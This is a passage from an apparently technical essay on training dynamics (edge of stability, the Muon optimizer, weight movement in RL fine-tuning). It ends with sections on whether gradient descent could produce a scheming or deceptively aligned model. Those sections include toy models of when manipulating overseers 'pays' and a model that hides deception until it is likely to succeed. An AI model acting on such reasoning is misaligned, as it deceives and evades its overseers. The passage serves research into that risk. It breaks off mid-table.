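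Technical reports on open language models describe what developers do when spikes occur anyway. *K2-V2* (2025) attributes many spikes to aggressive learning-rate schedules and to lag in Adam's running averages. Most of the spikes in that run came in the first 40% of training. Its developers rolled the model back to an earlier checkpoint only after wide spikes that they judged harmful. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers newer models with up to 375 billion parameters, in which spikes continued late into training. In the 32-billion-parameter model, only 52% of the spikes fell in the first 40% of the run, not much more than the 40% expected from an even spread. The size of the gradient was of little use in predicting spikes.

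Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint discards the updates made since then, including those from the spike, whereas a run that recovers on its own continues from the weights the spike produced. In the second case, as with the catapults in small networks, the loss curve alone cannot show whether the weights returned to the valley they had left.

### What the open evidence says about frontier models

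The developers of the most capable closed models generally don't publish their choice of optimizer, peak learning rates, minibatch sizes or schedules. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* that a growing number of developers use Muon, so some closed models may no longer rely on AdamW. Outsiders also cannot run the test of Cai and colleagues on a closed model, because it requires the weights, the optimizer's running averages and suitable training data.

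There is also less open evidence for larger models. Direct tests for the edge of stability under AdamW cover models with up to 787 million parameters, and measurements of progressive sharpening cover models with up to 7 billion. For models with hundreds of billions of parameters, there are records of loss spikes, which can have several causes.

Learning rates do not carry over directly from small models to large ones. In Cai and colleagues' runs, the highest peak rate that kept training near the edge fell from 0.01 to 0.00125 as the model grew from 104 million to 787 million parameters. Developers of large models may still face the same pressure to choose large minibatches and a rate close to the highest that works well, since a much lower rate wastes computing power. A frontier model trained that way with AdamW would probably spend much of its pretraining near the edge or somewhat past it,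 and could leave the edge as the learning rate decays.

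## Language-model pretraining with Muon

Some of the largest open models are now trained with Muon instead of AdamW for most of their weight matrices. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced this optimizer in a blog post, *Muon*. Muon's updates have a fixed length however steep the loss is, which changes both the stability threshold and what a "short step" means.

### Equal strength in every direction

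Most of a network's weights form matrices, each of which turns the signals entering a layer into the signals leaving it. Adam rescales the entries of a matrix one by one, while Muon treats the matrix as a whole. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each linking one direction of input to one direction of output. The strength of a pattern is its *singular value*. In symbols, M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain the directions and Σ the strengths. Muon adds up past gradients G, as ordinary momentum does, and then sets every strength to 1:

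M ← βM + G

W ← W − ηUVᵀ, where M = UΣVᵀ

Suppose there is no momentum and the gradient is the 2×2 matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). One of its patterns acts on inputs whose two entries are equal and has strength 9, and the other acts on inputs whose entries are opposite and has strength 1. Muon sets both strengths to 1, which gives the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). With η = 0.1, it therefore lowers the two diagonal weights by 0.1 and leaves the other two unchanged, even though their gradient is 4. A gradient a thousand times smaller would produce the same update.

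This is still a steepest-descent step, but with the size of a step measured by its largest singular value. Among all steps of size 1, the one along the identity matrix has the largest drop in loss predicted from the slope alone, 9 + 1 = 10. A step along the gradient, scaled down to size 1, has a predicted drop of only about 9.1.

Finding U and V exactly takes a lot of computation, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration. In one version, each round replaces every strength s with 2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵ and leaves the directions unchanged. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.83 after one round and 0.999 after two.

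### Large models trained with Muon

Moonlight, an early large model trained with Muon, has 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for any one token. Its developers trained it on 5.7 trillion tokens, according to *MuonAll* (2025). They then trained Kimi K2, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives the full update rule, which multiplies UVᵀ by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's longer side. A typical weight therefore moves by about 0.2η per update, similar to how far it moves under Adam.

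*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also used Muon for most of the model, but kept AdamW for the embedding and output layers and some smaller components. Kimi (2026) announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model trained by applying Muon to each attention head separately.

These reports differ from some research papers on how stable Muon is. *Musec* (Liu, Wang and Luo, 2026) attributes loss spikes and unbounded weight growth to the equalizing of strengths, and proposes capping only the largest ones. The developers of Kimi K2 report no loss spikes after the very beginning of the run, which their plot leaves out. But they had added a safeguard, because in an earlier test with a 53-billion-parameter model, plain Muon had driven the attention logits, the raw scores that determine how strongly tokens influence one another, above 1,000. Whenever a head's largest logit exceeded 100, they shrank the relevant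 weights directly, without using a gradient. If it reached 200, for example, they would scale two weight matrices by about 0.71 each, which halves the logit.

### An edge of stability for other measures of length

Ordinary sharpness uses Euclidean distance. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) defines a *generalized sharpness* for any measure of length. It is the greatest curvature along any step of size 1, using the measure of size that corresponds to the optimizer. For plain gradient descent this is the ordinary sharpness, and for an optimizer that rescales each weight it is the preconditioned sharpness. For Muon, the size of a step is the largest singular value in any layer's update.

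They trained small networks with full batches on CIFAR-10 and a small set of Shakespeare's text. One of their optimizers, spectral gradient descent, is Muon without momentum, with the update multiplied by the sum of the gradient's singular values. Its generalized sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there or slightly above. The ordinary sharpness remained far below 2/η throughout a run on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, so measuring it would not have revealed the edge. They also switched to a quadratic approximation of the loss partway through training. The run on the approximation followed the real one if they switched before the edge but quickly diverged if they switched at the edge, as in the 2021 study of plain gradient descent.

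Muon does not multiply its update by the sum of the gradient's singular values, so the matching quantity is the generalized sharpness divided by that sum. In their experiments, this ratio hovered near 2/η.

The ratio does not limit curvature as 2/η does for plain gradient descent. On a parabola of curvature a, Muon moves a single weight by η towards the minimum at every update. Once the weight is bouncing evenly between η/2 and −η/2, the gradient has size aη/2, so the curvature divided by the gradient size is 2/η for every a. The weight can therefore bounce without diverging at any curvature, though the loss is higher when the curvature is larger.

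The theory is also less complete than for plain gradient descent. Islamov and colleagues prove that, on a bowl-shaped quadratic, spectral gradient descent converges from any starting point if the generalized sharpness is below 2/η. Above 2/η, they prove divergence only from starting points on a particular line. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026) gives a reason a stronger result may be impossible in general. With other measures of length, different directions can have different thresholds, so at the same learning rate the descent can converge from some starting points and diverge from others.

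*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) found that Muon remained stable on CIFAR-10 above the threshold that applies to Adam and similar optimizers. The paper describes Muon's exact stability boundary as an open question. Islamov and colleagues' ratio is a good candidate for this boundary, but they did not test it with minibatches or momentum.

### Three signs of the edge that separate

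When plain gradient descent runs on a parabola with curvature 2/η, the loss stays the same from one update to the next, each update exactly reverses the one before, and the run is on the verge of diverging. Chen and colleagues examine whether these three conditions still coincide when language models train with Muon. They use Islamov and colleagues' ratio to determine when a run is on the verge of diverging, and measure reversal by the cosine between successive updates, which is −1 for an exact reversal, 0 for updates at right angles and 1 for updates in the same direction.

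For the loss, they calculate the expected change over one update, averaged over the possible minibatches. Let N be the sum of the singular values of the full gradient. Let ρ be the fraction of the full gradient's predicted drop in loss that minibatch updates achieve on average, and let s be the average curvature along those updates, divided by N. Then

expected change in loss = (η²N/2)(s − 2ρ/η)

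The expected change is zero when s = 2ρ/η, a condition they call *loss balance*. With full batches, ρ is 1 and the condition is s = 2/η. But s is the curvature along the updates taken, while the generalized sharpness is the greatest curvature along any update of that size, so the two need not be close.

One of their examples shows that the change in loss does not determine whether updates reverse. In it, the weights form a 3×3 matrix, the loss is half the squared distance from a target matrix, and only the diagonal weights differ from their targets. With η = 1, Muon moves each diagonal weight by 1 towards its target.

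| | Start A | Start B |
|---|---|---|
| Distances from the target | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 1.1, 1.2 |
| Loss | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Distances after one update | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | −0.9, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Loss after one update | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Cosine between this update and the next | −1 | 0.33 |

The loss falls by 0.90 in both cases. From start A, all three weights overshoot, so the next update takes them back to where they began. From start B, only one weight overshoots.

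Chen and colleagues then trained a model with 130 million parameters on 5.2 billion tokens of web text, without momentum, using a warmup-stable-decay schedule at four peak learning rates. While the learning rate was constant, s was typically 4% to 6% below the value for loss balance. The generalized sharpness, divided by N, was much larger than s and approached its own threshold of 2/η later. Loss on held-out text kept improving over longer periods. Chen and colleagues found loss balance again in models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on about 40 billion tokens.

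Loss balance is partly to be expected, because the loss cannot fall below zero. At one checkpoint of a 22-million-parameter model, the loss was 4.36, and their measurements imply that the slope alone would have lowered it by about 0.08 per update. At that rate the loss would have reached zero within 60 updates, but the run had 4,000 left, so curvature had to cancel nearly all of the predicted drop. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this, similar to Litman's result for plain gradient descent.

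Successive updates, by contrast, were far from reversing. The median cosine between them was between −0.048 and −0.032 in the 130-million-parameter runs. Minibatch noise alone could produce values near zero, because two directions in a space with millions of dimensions are usually almost at right angles. Chen and colleagues checked this by freezing a small Transformer at various points in training and comparing updates from different minibatches. The average cosine between these updates was slightly positive, whereas more than 99% of pairs of successive updates during the constant phase had a negative cosine. So some bouncing does occur, and it was stronger with larger minibatches.

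The cosine between successive Muon updates can also be near zero when there is strong bouncing in a few directions. Suppose each gradient contains two patterns, with strengths 10 and 1, and only the stronger one changes sign from one step to the next. The cosine between the gradients is −0.98, but the cosine between the Muon updates is 0, because Muon gives both patterns equal strength. This may be why replacing Muon with plain SGD in the same model gave more negative cosines.

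Momentum changes the cosine further. The main experiments left it out, although Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 were trained with it. In one additional run with the 130-million-parameter model and a momentum of 0.95, the median cosine was +0.71 because successive updates shared most of their past gradients. Even so, s still hovered around its value for loss balance.

### Higher loss now, lower loss later

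Chen and colleagues also took one checkpoint each from the models with 22 million and 130 million parameters and continued training at half, the same, or double the current learning rate of 0.04. The table gives the expected change in loss over the next update. The change predicted from the slope alone is derived from their measurements.

| New learning rate | 22 million: from slope alone | 22 million: expected | 130 million: from slope alone | 130 million: expected |
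|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.039 | −0.020 | −0.038 | −0.019 |
| 0.04 | −0.078 | −0.0003 | −0.076 | −0.002 |
| 0.08 | −0.157 | +0.152 | −0.151 | +0.133 |

Doubling the learning rate doubles the drop in loss due to the slope but roughly quadruples the rise due to curvature. When a run is near loss balance, raising the rate therefore increases the loss at first, and lowering the rate reduces it at first.

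By the end of the schedule, however, the run with the doubled rate had the lowest validation loss in both models. The initial rise was temporary, and after 1,000 updates at the new rate the larger model was almost exactly at loss balance again. This fits the river-valley picture of pretraining. Each branch used a single random seed, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, accepting only changes that brought an immediate improvement would have meant rejecting the best of the three rates.

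### What a fixed step length does to locality

Muon's direction still comes from the current gradient and, with momentum, from past ones, so training uses only local information. Unlike gradient descent, Muon limits the length of each step however large the gradient is, so a sudden steep gradient cannot move the weights far in a single update. In the W-shaped landscape used earlier, gradient descent with η = 0.5 jumped from x = 2 over the ridge to −1. Muon without momentum moves only to 1.5, because its step cannot be longer than η.

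The comparison reverses where the slope is small. At η = 1.1, gradient descent settles into a small bounce around the minimum at x = 1 and never leaves that valley. If Muon starts at 1.01, where the slope is only 0.02, it still moves the full 1.1 to −0.09, just past the ridge. It then bounces between −0.09 and −1.19, in the other valley. Muon can therefore leave a valley even from near the bottom if the valley is narrow compared with η.

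Whether this happens in language models depends on how wide their valleys are in the directions that Muon strengthens. Neither Islamov and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues looked for barriers between the weights before and after an update. With a constant learning rate, Muon also cannot settle at a minimum, because its steps do not shrink with the gradient. They shorten only when the schedule lowers η.

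## Reinforcement learning after pretraining: how far the weights move

A pretrained language model can continue a text, but developers also want it to solve problems and carry out tasks. Much of its later training is *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model produces responses and each one receives a numerical reward. According to many accounts, a model might acquire goals of its own during RL, because RL rewards it for what it achieves, whereas pretraining rewards it for predicting what someone else wrote. Carlsmith's argument also concerns goals that would earn more reward. Pretraining often runs near the edge of stability, but RL has a different objective and far smaller learning rates, so the pretraining results may not apply to it.

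### What a policy-gradient update does

In RL the model is a *policy* π, which gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). As Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, explain, one can estimate the gradient of the expected reward by sampling responses from the model and averaging

A ∇ log π(y | x)

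The *advantage* A measures how much better a response did than expected. Moving the weights along this average makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt. It computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem eight times, and a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If two answers are correct, each of them has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the update.

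The average contains only responses that the model produced. If the model never uses a strategy that would earn a high reward, no term pushes directly towards that strategy, although updates on other responses may make it more likely by accident. RL therefore depends on local information in an additional way, because each update is based only on the current model's behaviour and the slope at its current weights.

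### What keeps the updates small

Developers often use one batch of responses for several updates, so the model changes while the responses stay the same. To limit the effect, GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model generated it. If r is the ratio of the two, the method maximizes the average of

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" replaces r with the nearest value in the given range. With ε = 0.2, suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and belongs to a good response. Once its probability exceeds 0.12, the expression stops growing and the token drops out of the gradient. In a bad response, the token drops out once its probability is below 0.08.

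A single update can carry r well past the clipping boundary, so clipping is not a hard limit. Clipping also has no effect on the first update after sampling, when r is 1 for every token. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a technical report on training models for operations research, gives a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 for one run, but the range should hardly matter there because the run makes at most one update per batch.

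*Gradient clipping* shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit. With Adam, which already removes the gradient's overall scale, clipping mainly limits sudden spikes. Many developers also discourage drift from the starting model by subtracting a penalty proportional to the *KL divergence*. This is the average of log(π/π_start) over the current model's responses, where π and π_start are the probabilities of a response under the current and starting models. Some developers omit the penalty. The *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes 150 updates without it in which the KL divergence stayed below 0.3, so other parts of the recipe were enough to prevent a large drift.

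### Learning rates and distances

The low learning rate is probably the most important of these restraints. Two papers give the rates for successive stages of training OLMo 2 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) pretrains the model on 50 billion tokens, while *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) starts from a checkpoint that the model's developers had trained on 4 trillion.

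| Stage | After 50 billion tokens | After 4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | – |
| Further training on selected text | – | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example responses | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Training on pairs of better and worse responses | – | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| RL | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Larger models show a similar gap. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports peak pretraining rates of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6 × 10⁻⁴ for one with 32 billion. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* and the Leum-VL report both use 10⁻⁶ for RL. These published RL rates are several hundred times smaller than the pretraining rates. The comparison assumes an Adam-type optimizer, since plain SGD needs a much larger rate in RL, according to *Do We Need Adam?* (2026).

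Adam moves a weight by about the learning rate η per update when successive gradients agree, so 1,000 updates at η = 10⁻⁶ move it by at most about 10⁻³. If the gradients' signs were random, the weight would move closer to 3 × 10⁻⁵. At the pretraining rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴, a weight can move 10⁻³ in three updates.

The bound is approximate because a gradient much larger than its recent average produces a longer step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) uses a worst case of 10η per update, which would raise the ceiling to 10⁻². But a weight cannot keep taking such steps, because the large gradients soon raise ν.

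For comparison, *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026) reports a median weight size of 0.025 in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. A movement of 10⁻³ is 4% of that median.

### How many weights change?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, counting two values as equal if they differ by no more than 10⁻⁵. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged even after more than 8,000 updates. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

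They then repeated two training runs while freezing the weights that had not changed the first time. On average, the new models did at least as well as the originals, and every weight was within 10⁻⁴ of its value in the original run.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that so few weights change because the model trains on responses it was already likely to produce. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar responses left only about 7% unchanged. The drift penalty made little difference, with 69.8% of the weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without it.

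Much of the effect comes from rounding. Most models run in BF16, a number format that stores only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.025, neighbouring BF16 values are 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ apart. The optimizer updates a more precise copy of the weights, but the model generates responses with the rounded copy. A weight that starts exactly on a BF16 value near 0.025 has to change by 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ before the rounded copy changes. At η = 10⁻⁶ this takes about 61 updates in the same direction, after which the rounded weight jumps by 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

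Miahi and Belilovsky confirmed that the gradients are not sparse. In their GRPO runs at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each update, yet about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. Nazemi and colleagues found that 98.8% of the weights were unchanged after four updates in BF16, compared with 90.8% in FP16, whose values are spaced eight times more closely.

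This rounding also slows learning. In Nazemi and colleagues' experiments, BF16 needed more rounds of training than FP16 to reach the same reward. Doubling the learning rate closed the gap, but at high rewards the model had drifted about 1.5 times as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the rounded weight correct on average, also closed the gap, with little extra drift.

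Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, object to the fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ because the spacing of BF16 values depends on their size. With a test that allows for this, they found 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged in a different set of RL models. Most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, and they cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that it also mostly disappears when the weights are stored with 32 bits.

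But rounding does not explain which weights change. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one part of the network, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They argue that the pretrained model's structure steers RL away from the dominant patterns in each weight matrix and towards directions of low curvature. If so, RL may mostly avoid the sharp directions of its objective. However, the evidence they list concerns the singular values and vectors of the weight matrices, which need not match those sharp directions.

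The share of unchanged weights is therefore a poor measure of how far training has gone, because it depends strongly on the learning rate and the number format. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, examines the path itself by moving the final weights of an RL run around within a plane and measuring the reward at each point. Reward and response length rose together along one direction until the responses reached the length limit. This suggests a gradual slope, at least within that plane.

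### Is this stage at the edge of stability?

No published work appears to test whether RL on language models runs at the edge of stability. The low learning rate does not settle the question. With β₁ = 0.9, Adam's stability threshold for the preconditioned sharpness is 38/η, which is 38 million at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, compared with 95,000 at 4 × 10⁻⁴. But if gradients are much smaller in RL than in pretraining, the preconditioned sharpness could also be much higher, even with the same curvature.

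The edge of stability does occur in some other kinds of RL. In *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Iordan, Deisenroth and Rosca (2023) studied agents that learn to predict the value of each action. They saw a strong effect in DQN, whose loss resembles squared error for small errors, but not in C51, which uses cross-entropy. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers policies that choose a continuous action, such as a motor's force, with random variation of size σ. Under its assumptions, the expected sharpness is proportional to 1/σ², so halving σ quadruples it. This prediction does not apply directly to language models, which choose among separate tokens. For them, greater confidence tends to lower the curvature, as it does late in training under cross-entropy.

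For GRPO itself, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, model the average reward as a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring. If K is the stiffness of the spring, μ the momentum and N the number of updates by which the sampled responses lag behind the model, training becomes unstable when

KηN > 1 − μ

So doubling the lag halves the highest stable learning rate. The formula matched a simple problem in which a policy chooses among a few fixed options. The language-model runs did not test it, because their rewards approached a plateau without oscillating. The weights could still oscillate along a few sharp directions even if the reward curve were smooth.

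*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) measured flatness after training. Small random changes to the weights raised the GRPO loss by 0.443 after ordinary training, but by 0.060 after training with a method that seeks flat regions. Because this compares only the final weights, it cannot show whether curvature limited the steps during training.

Melo and colleagues come closer by estimating curvature during training, using only the model's last layer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO at a standard setting and at an aggressive one, with a learning rate five times higher and batches one-twelfth the size. At the aggressive setting, the model learned faster at first, but then its accuracy collapsed to well below its starting level, and the estimated curvature along the updates became very high. Leaving out the tokens with the largest predicted effects, fewer than 8% of the total,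 prevented the collapse, so those tokens probably helped cause it. However, the researchers did not compare the curvature with a stability threshold.

Researchers could test directly whether a run is at the edge of stability by fixing a batch of responses and their advantages, then using the method of Kalra and colleagues to find the learning rate at which the next update would make the clipped objective worse. If that rate kept settling near the one in use, the run would probably be at the edge. They could check this by raising the learning rate partway through and watching for a catapult, as Andreyev and Beneventano did with image classifiers. Measuring the true expected reward would be harder, because every trial rate would need fresh responses and the result would depend on which ones the model produced.

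### Small steps and sudden collapses

The usual learning rates can't be changed much without harming training. Miahi and Belilovsky report that their GRPO runs became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) reports that RL is more sensitive to the learning rate than supervised fine-tuning. A rate that is too low only slows supervised fine-tuning, but in RL a rate that is too low or too high substantially reduces the reward.

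A collapse can start with a rounding difference rather than a step that is too long. Large RL systems usually generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and rounding can make the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) finds that this mismatch can trigger a collapse by itself. In Nazemi and colleagues' BF16 runs, the reward collapsed only when the program that generated the responses used a compiler optimization.

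*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch also depends on the optimization, because it grows with gradient noise and as the model changes. Cutting the learning rate when responses suddenly became longer kept training stable and reduced the mismatch. These findings are compatible if a small numerical error starts the problem and later updates amplify it.

Collapses are weak evidence that RL could suddenly produce a new goal, because damaging a model's abilities is much easier than building a coherent strategy. But they show that models a short distance apart in weight space can behave very differently.

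Simple arithmetic makes this less surprising. Suppose a unit adds up 4,096 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.025 with a random sign. The sum is typically about 1.6. If training moves every weight by 10⁻³ in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by 4.1, although each weight changes by only 4%. Small changes in token probability also multiply over a long response. If each of 8,192 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 3,600 times as likely, while every token's ratio r stays far inside the clipping range.

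In reinforcement learning, the updated model generates the next batch of responses, so a change in its behaviour also changes the data for later updates. In pretraining, the text does not depend on what the model does.

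## Does any of this bring a schemer within reach?

Models with similar weights can behave very differently, so a schemer might be close to an ordinary model in weight space. There are several arguments that training would still not reach it because gradient descent is local, but "local" has different senses in these arguments, and long steps affect only some of those senses.

### Why half-formed scheming might not pay

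Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a schemer could arise. A model might acquire an ambitious long-term goal for reasons unrelated to deception, perhaps because pursuing it correlated with high reward, and then play along with training to protect that goal once it understands that it is being trained. Alternatively, training might create the long-term goal because a model that has one will play along and so earn more reward.

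The objection from small steps applies only when training has to create the goal in this way. Carlsmith considers it relatively strong there, though not decisive. He objects to the other route because it is unclear why a model would acquire such an ambitious goal at all.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gives the example of a model that cares about gold coins during the current episode (a single run of a task) and comes to care about gold coins over all time. This change is simple to describe, since it only removes a time limit, but Carlsmith asks whether the gradient would reflect the benefit of making it. The most natural way for it to do so would be a smooth transition in which each small change brings a little more of the benefit of scheming, and it isn't clear that such a transition exists. The transition is even harder if the model also has to develop new machinery for planning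 its deception.

*Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* (Wheaton, 2023) gives a more specific reason for doubt. Deceptive alignment, which here means much the same as scheming, requires both a goal that extends beyond training and an awareness of being in training. A model unaware of its training gains nothing from a slightly longer-term goal, and becoming slightly more aware does not lead a model to deceive if it has no long-term goal. Each partial derivative measures the effect of one change while everything else stays fixed, so Wheaton expects the gradient to push towards neither change. A longer-term goal would lower the reward, because it would compete with the training task. It would also have to extend past the end of a very long training process before deception was worthwhile.

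A model with two variables makes this concrete. Let a be how far the goals reach into the future and b the awareness of training, neither of which can fall below zero. Suppose that they change the reward by

R = ab − c(a + b)

The product ab is the gain from playing along, which requires both a and b, and c is the penalty per unit of each. The derivative of R is b − c with respect to a, and a − c with respect to b. With c = 0.1 and both variables at zero, both derivatives are −0.1, so training holds them at zero. R would be 0.8 higher at a = b = 1, but if a and b rise together from zero, R falls to −0.01 when both are 0.1 and does not return to zero until both reach 0.2.

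The argument works only if each ingredient does some harm by itself, as well as needing the other. If that harm, c, is zero, the starting point is flat, and any small positive amounts of a and b reinforce each other and grow.

Gradient descent changes all the weights at once, whereas natural selection mostly has to wait for one useful mutation at a time. Still, each component of the gradient is calculated with the other weights held fixed. Gradient descent can build two parts together if each already brings some benefit, but it gets no advance signal that two parts would be valuable together if each is useless alone.

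A related argument assumes that a model's abilities change continuously with its weights. Training would then have to produce a model that can fool only careless supervisors before it produced one that can fool careful ones. If developers set traps for the less skilled model and penalize the attempts they catch, it will get less reward than a model that never manipulates, so gradient descent should move away from manipulation before it produces the more skilled model.

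For example, suppose honest work gets an average reward of 0.5, successful manipulation gets 1 and failed manipulation gets −1. If an attempt at manipulation succeeds with probability q, its average reward is 2q − 1, which is higher than the average for honest work only when q is above 0.75. Training a model with q = 0.3 will make it attempt manipulation less often.

The weakness of this argument is that a model can become skilled at deception without ever attempting it. Explaining science to confused students, for example, also takes persuasion and an understanding of how people think. A model that plans ahead might consider deception many times and reject it as too risky, until its general skill has pushed q past 0.75. From then on attempts are worth the risk, and training never had to go through a period of clumsy attempts. A continuous change can also be very steep, particularly in models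 with memory, which do much of their learning between updates.

### The case that each step pays

Xu argues in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (2020) that SGD systematically favours deception, because models learn to deceive faster than SGD corrects their goals. Once a model's own goal agrees with the intended one in 99% of cases, SGD can correct it only through the remaining 1%, so the correction becomes very slow. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning about the world, including about training, because this helps with almost any task. A model that predicts text well, for instance, has to predict text about SGD. As the model understands training better, it becomes slightly better at deception, and Xu holds that each such improvement slightly lowers the loss. In a toy calculation, the model can deceive from step 125, well before its goal matches the intended one.

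In the two-variable model, this means that b rises because it has benefits that don't depend on a. If those benefits hold b at 0.3, the derivative with respect to a is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 even at a = 0. The ridge has disappeared, so an optimizer that takes tiny steps and never lowers the reward will still reach a large a.

Wheaton and Xu therefore disagree more about what a model learns for other reasons than about gradient descent. Wheaton expects pretraining to produce little awareness of training, because most internet text contains nothing about the model's own situation.

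Xu suggests that long-term goals may come naturally, because caring about apples in general is simpler than caring only about apples in this episode. A reply published with Xu's essay objects that a model starts with no goals, and that predicting distant outcomes is too sophisticated an ability to emerge without a reward for it. The reply also accuses Xu of assuming a deceptive model to show how a model could become deceptive.

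The product ab favours Xu in one respect, because it gives some benefit to every small increase in a. Wheaton's point about the length of training suggests instead that a longer horizon brings no benefit until it extends past the end of training. Suppose that the gain is zero up to a = 0.5 and b(a − 0.5) after that. With b = 0.3, R then falls from −0.03 at a = 0 to −0.08 at a = 0.5, and gets back to −0.03 only at a = 0.75. More awareness doesn't remove this barrier, because below a = 0.5 the slope of R in a is −0.1 whatever b is.

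Xu also concedes that the first steps may not improve performance. If 90% of the pictures in a training set show cats, a model with a crude idea of its training might conclude that it gets rewarded for answering "cat". It would do worse by acting on that idea than by pursuing the goal it already had. The clumsy manipulator has the same problem, but because of poor skill rather than a poor understanding of training.

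Both sides also appeal to *adversarial examples*, here meaning training tasks on which the model's own goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour. Wheaton thinks these would correct the model's goal before the model was capable of deception. Xu replies that a deceptive model that understands the intended goal also does well on these tasks, so training on them encourages understanding that goal as much as adopting it. Wheaton's argument seems stronger if the examples come early enough, and Xu's seems stronger if the model already understands its training.

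### What each argument needs

The arguments can now be matched with the three senses of "local".

| Argument | Sense of "local" it relies on | Effect of long steps |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith: training cannot hop to a scheming goal | Local information and short steps | Weaker if one step can cross the gap |
| Wheaton: neither ingredient pays without the other | Local information | Little |
| Clumsy manipulation earns less than none | Short steps and monotone descent | Weaker if the low-reward stretch is narrow |
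| Xu: each step towards deception pays | None | None, since the path already leads downhill |

In nearly all practical training, the loss sometimes rises, so an argument that needs every update to be an improvement fails as stated. But at the edge of stability, the loss rises mostly because the weights swing up a valley wall and back. To pass through a stretch of clumsy manipulation, the weights would have to keep moving in the same direction despite lower reward. In the small networks where researchers have tested the central flow, the loss does not show that kind of sustained rise along the averaged path.

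So the argument keeps much of its force if it is stated more carefully, to require improvement over hundreds of updates. Training could still cross a stretch without improvement if one step is long enough to clear it, if momentum carries the weights over a short rise in the loss, or if several minibatches in a row happen to push the weights the same way. How often any of these matters depends on how wide the stretch is.

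Wheaton's argument does not depend on step size. In the two-variable model with c = 0.1, a larger learning rate at a = b = 0 only lengthens the step away from scheming. Oscillation at the edge of stability also pushes training towards lower curvature, but lower curvature has no known connection with the benefits of deception.

Gradient descent uses only local information, so it cannot steer toward a schemer beyond a ridge, but it could still get there by accident. The same weights serve many purposes, so updates that improve something else can also change a and b. If such a side effect, or noise, brings a + b above 0.2, gradient descent then moves the weights the rest of the way to the schemer.

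### Two basins at a learning rate of 0.01

A long step would matter only if it carried the weights out of an ordinary model's basin and into a schemer's. Plain gradient descent with η = 0.01 has a stability threshold of 200. Suppose the ordinary basin is a parabola that extends 0.1 to either side of its minimum, and the weights start 0.001 from that minimum.

| Curvature of the ordinary basin | Multiplier per update | Distance from the minimum after 12 updates |
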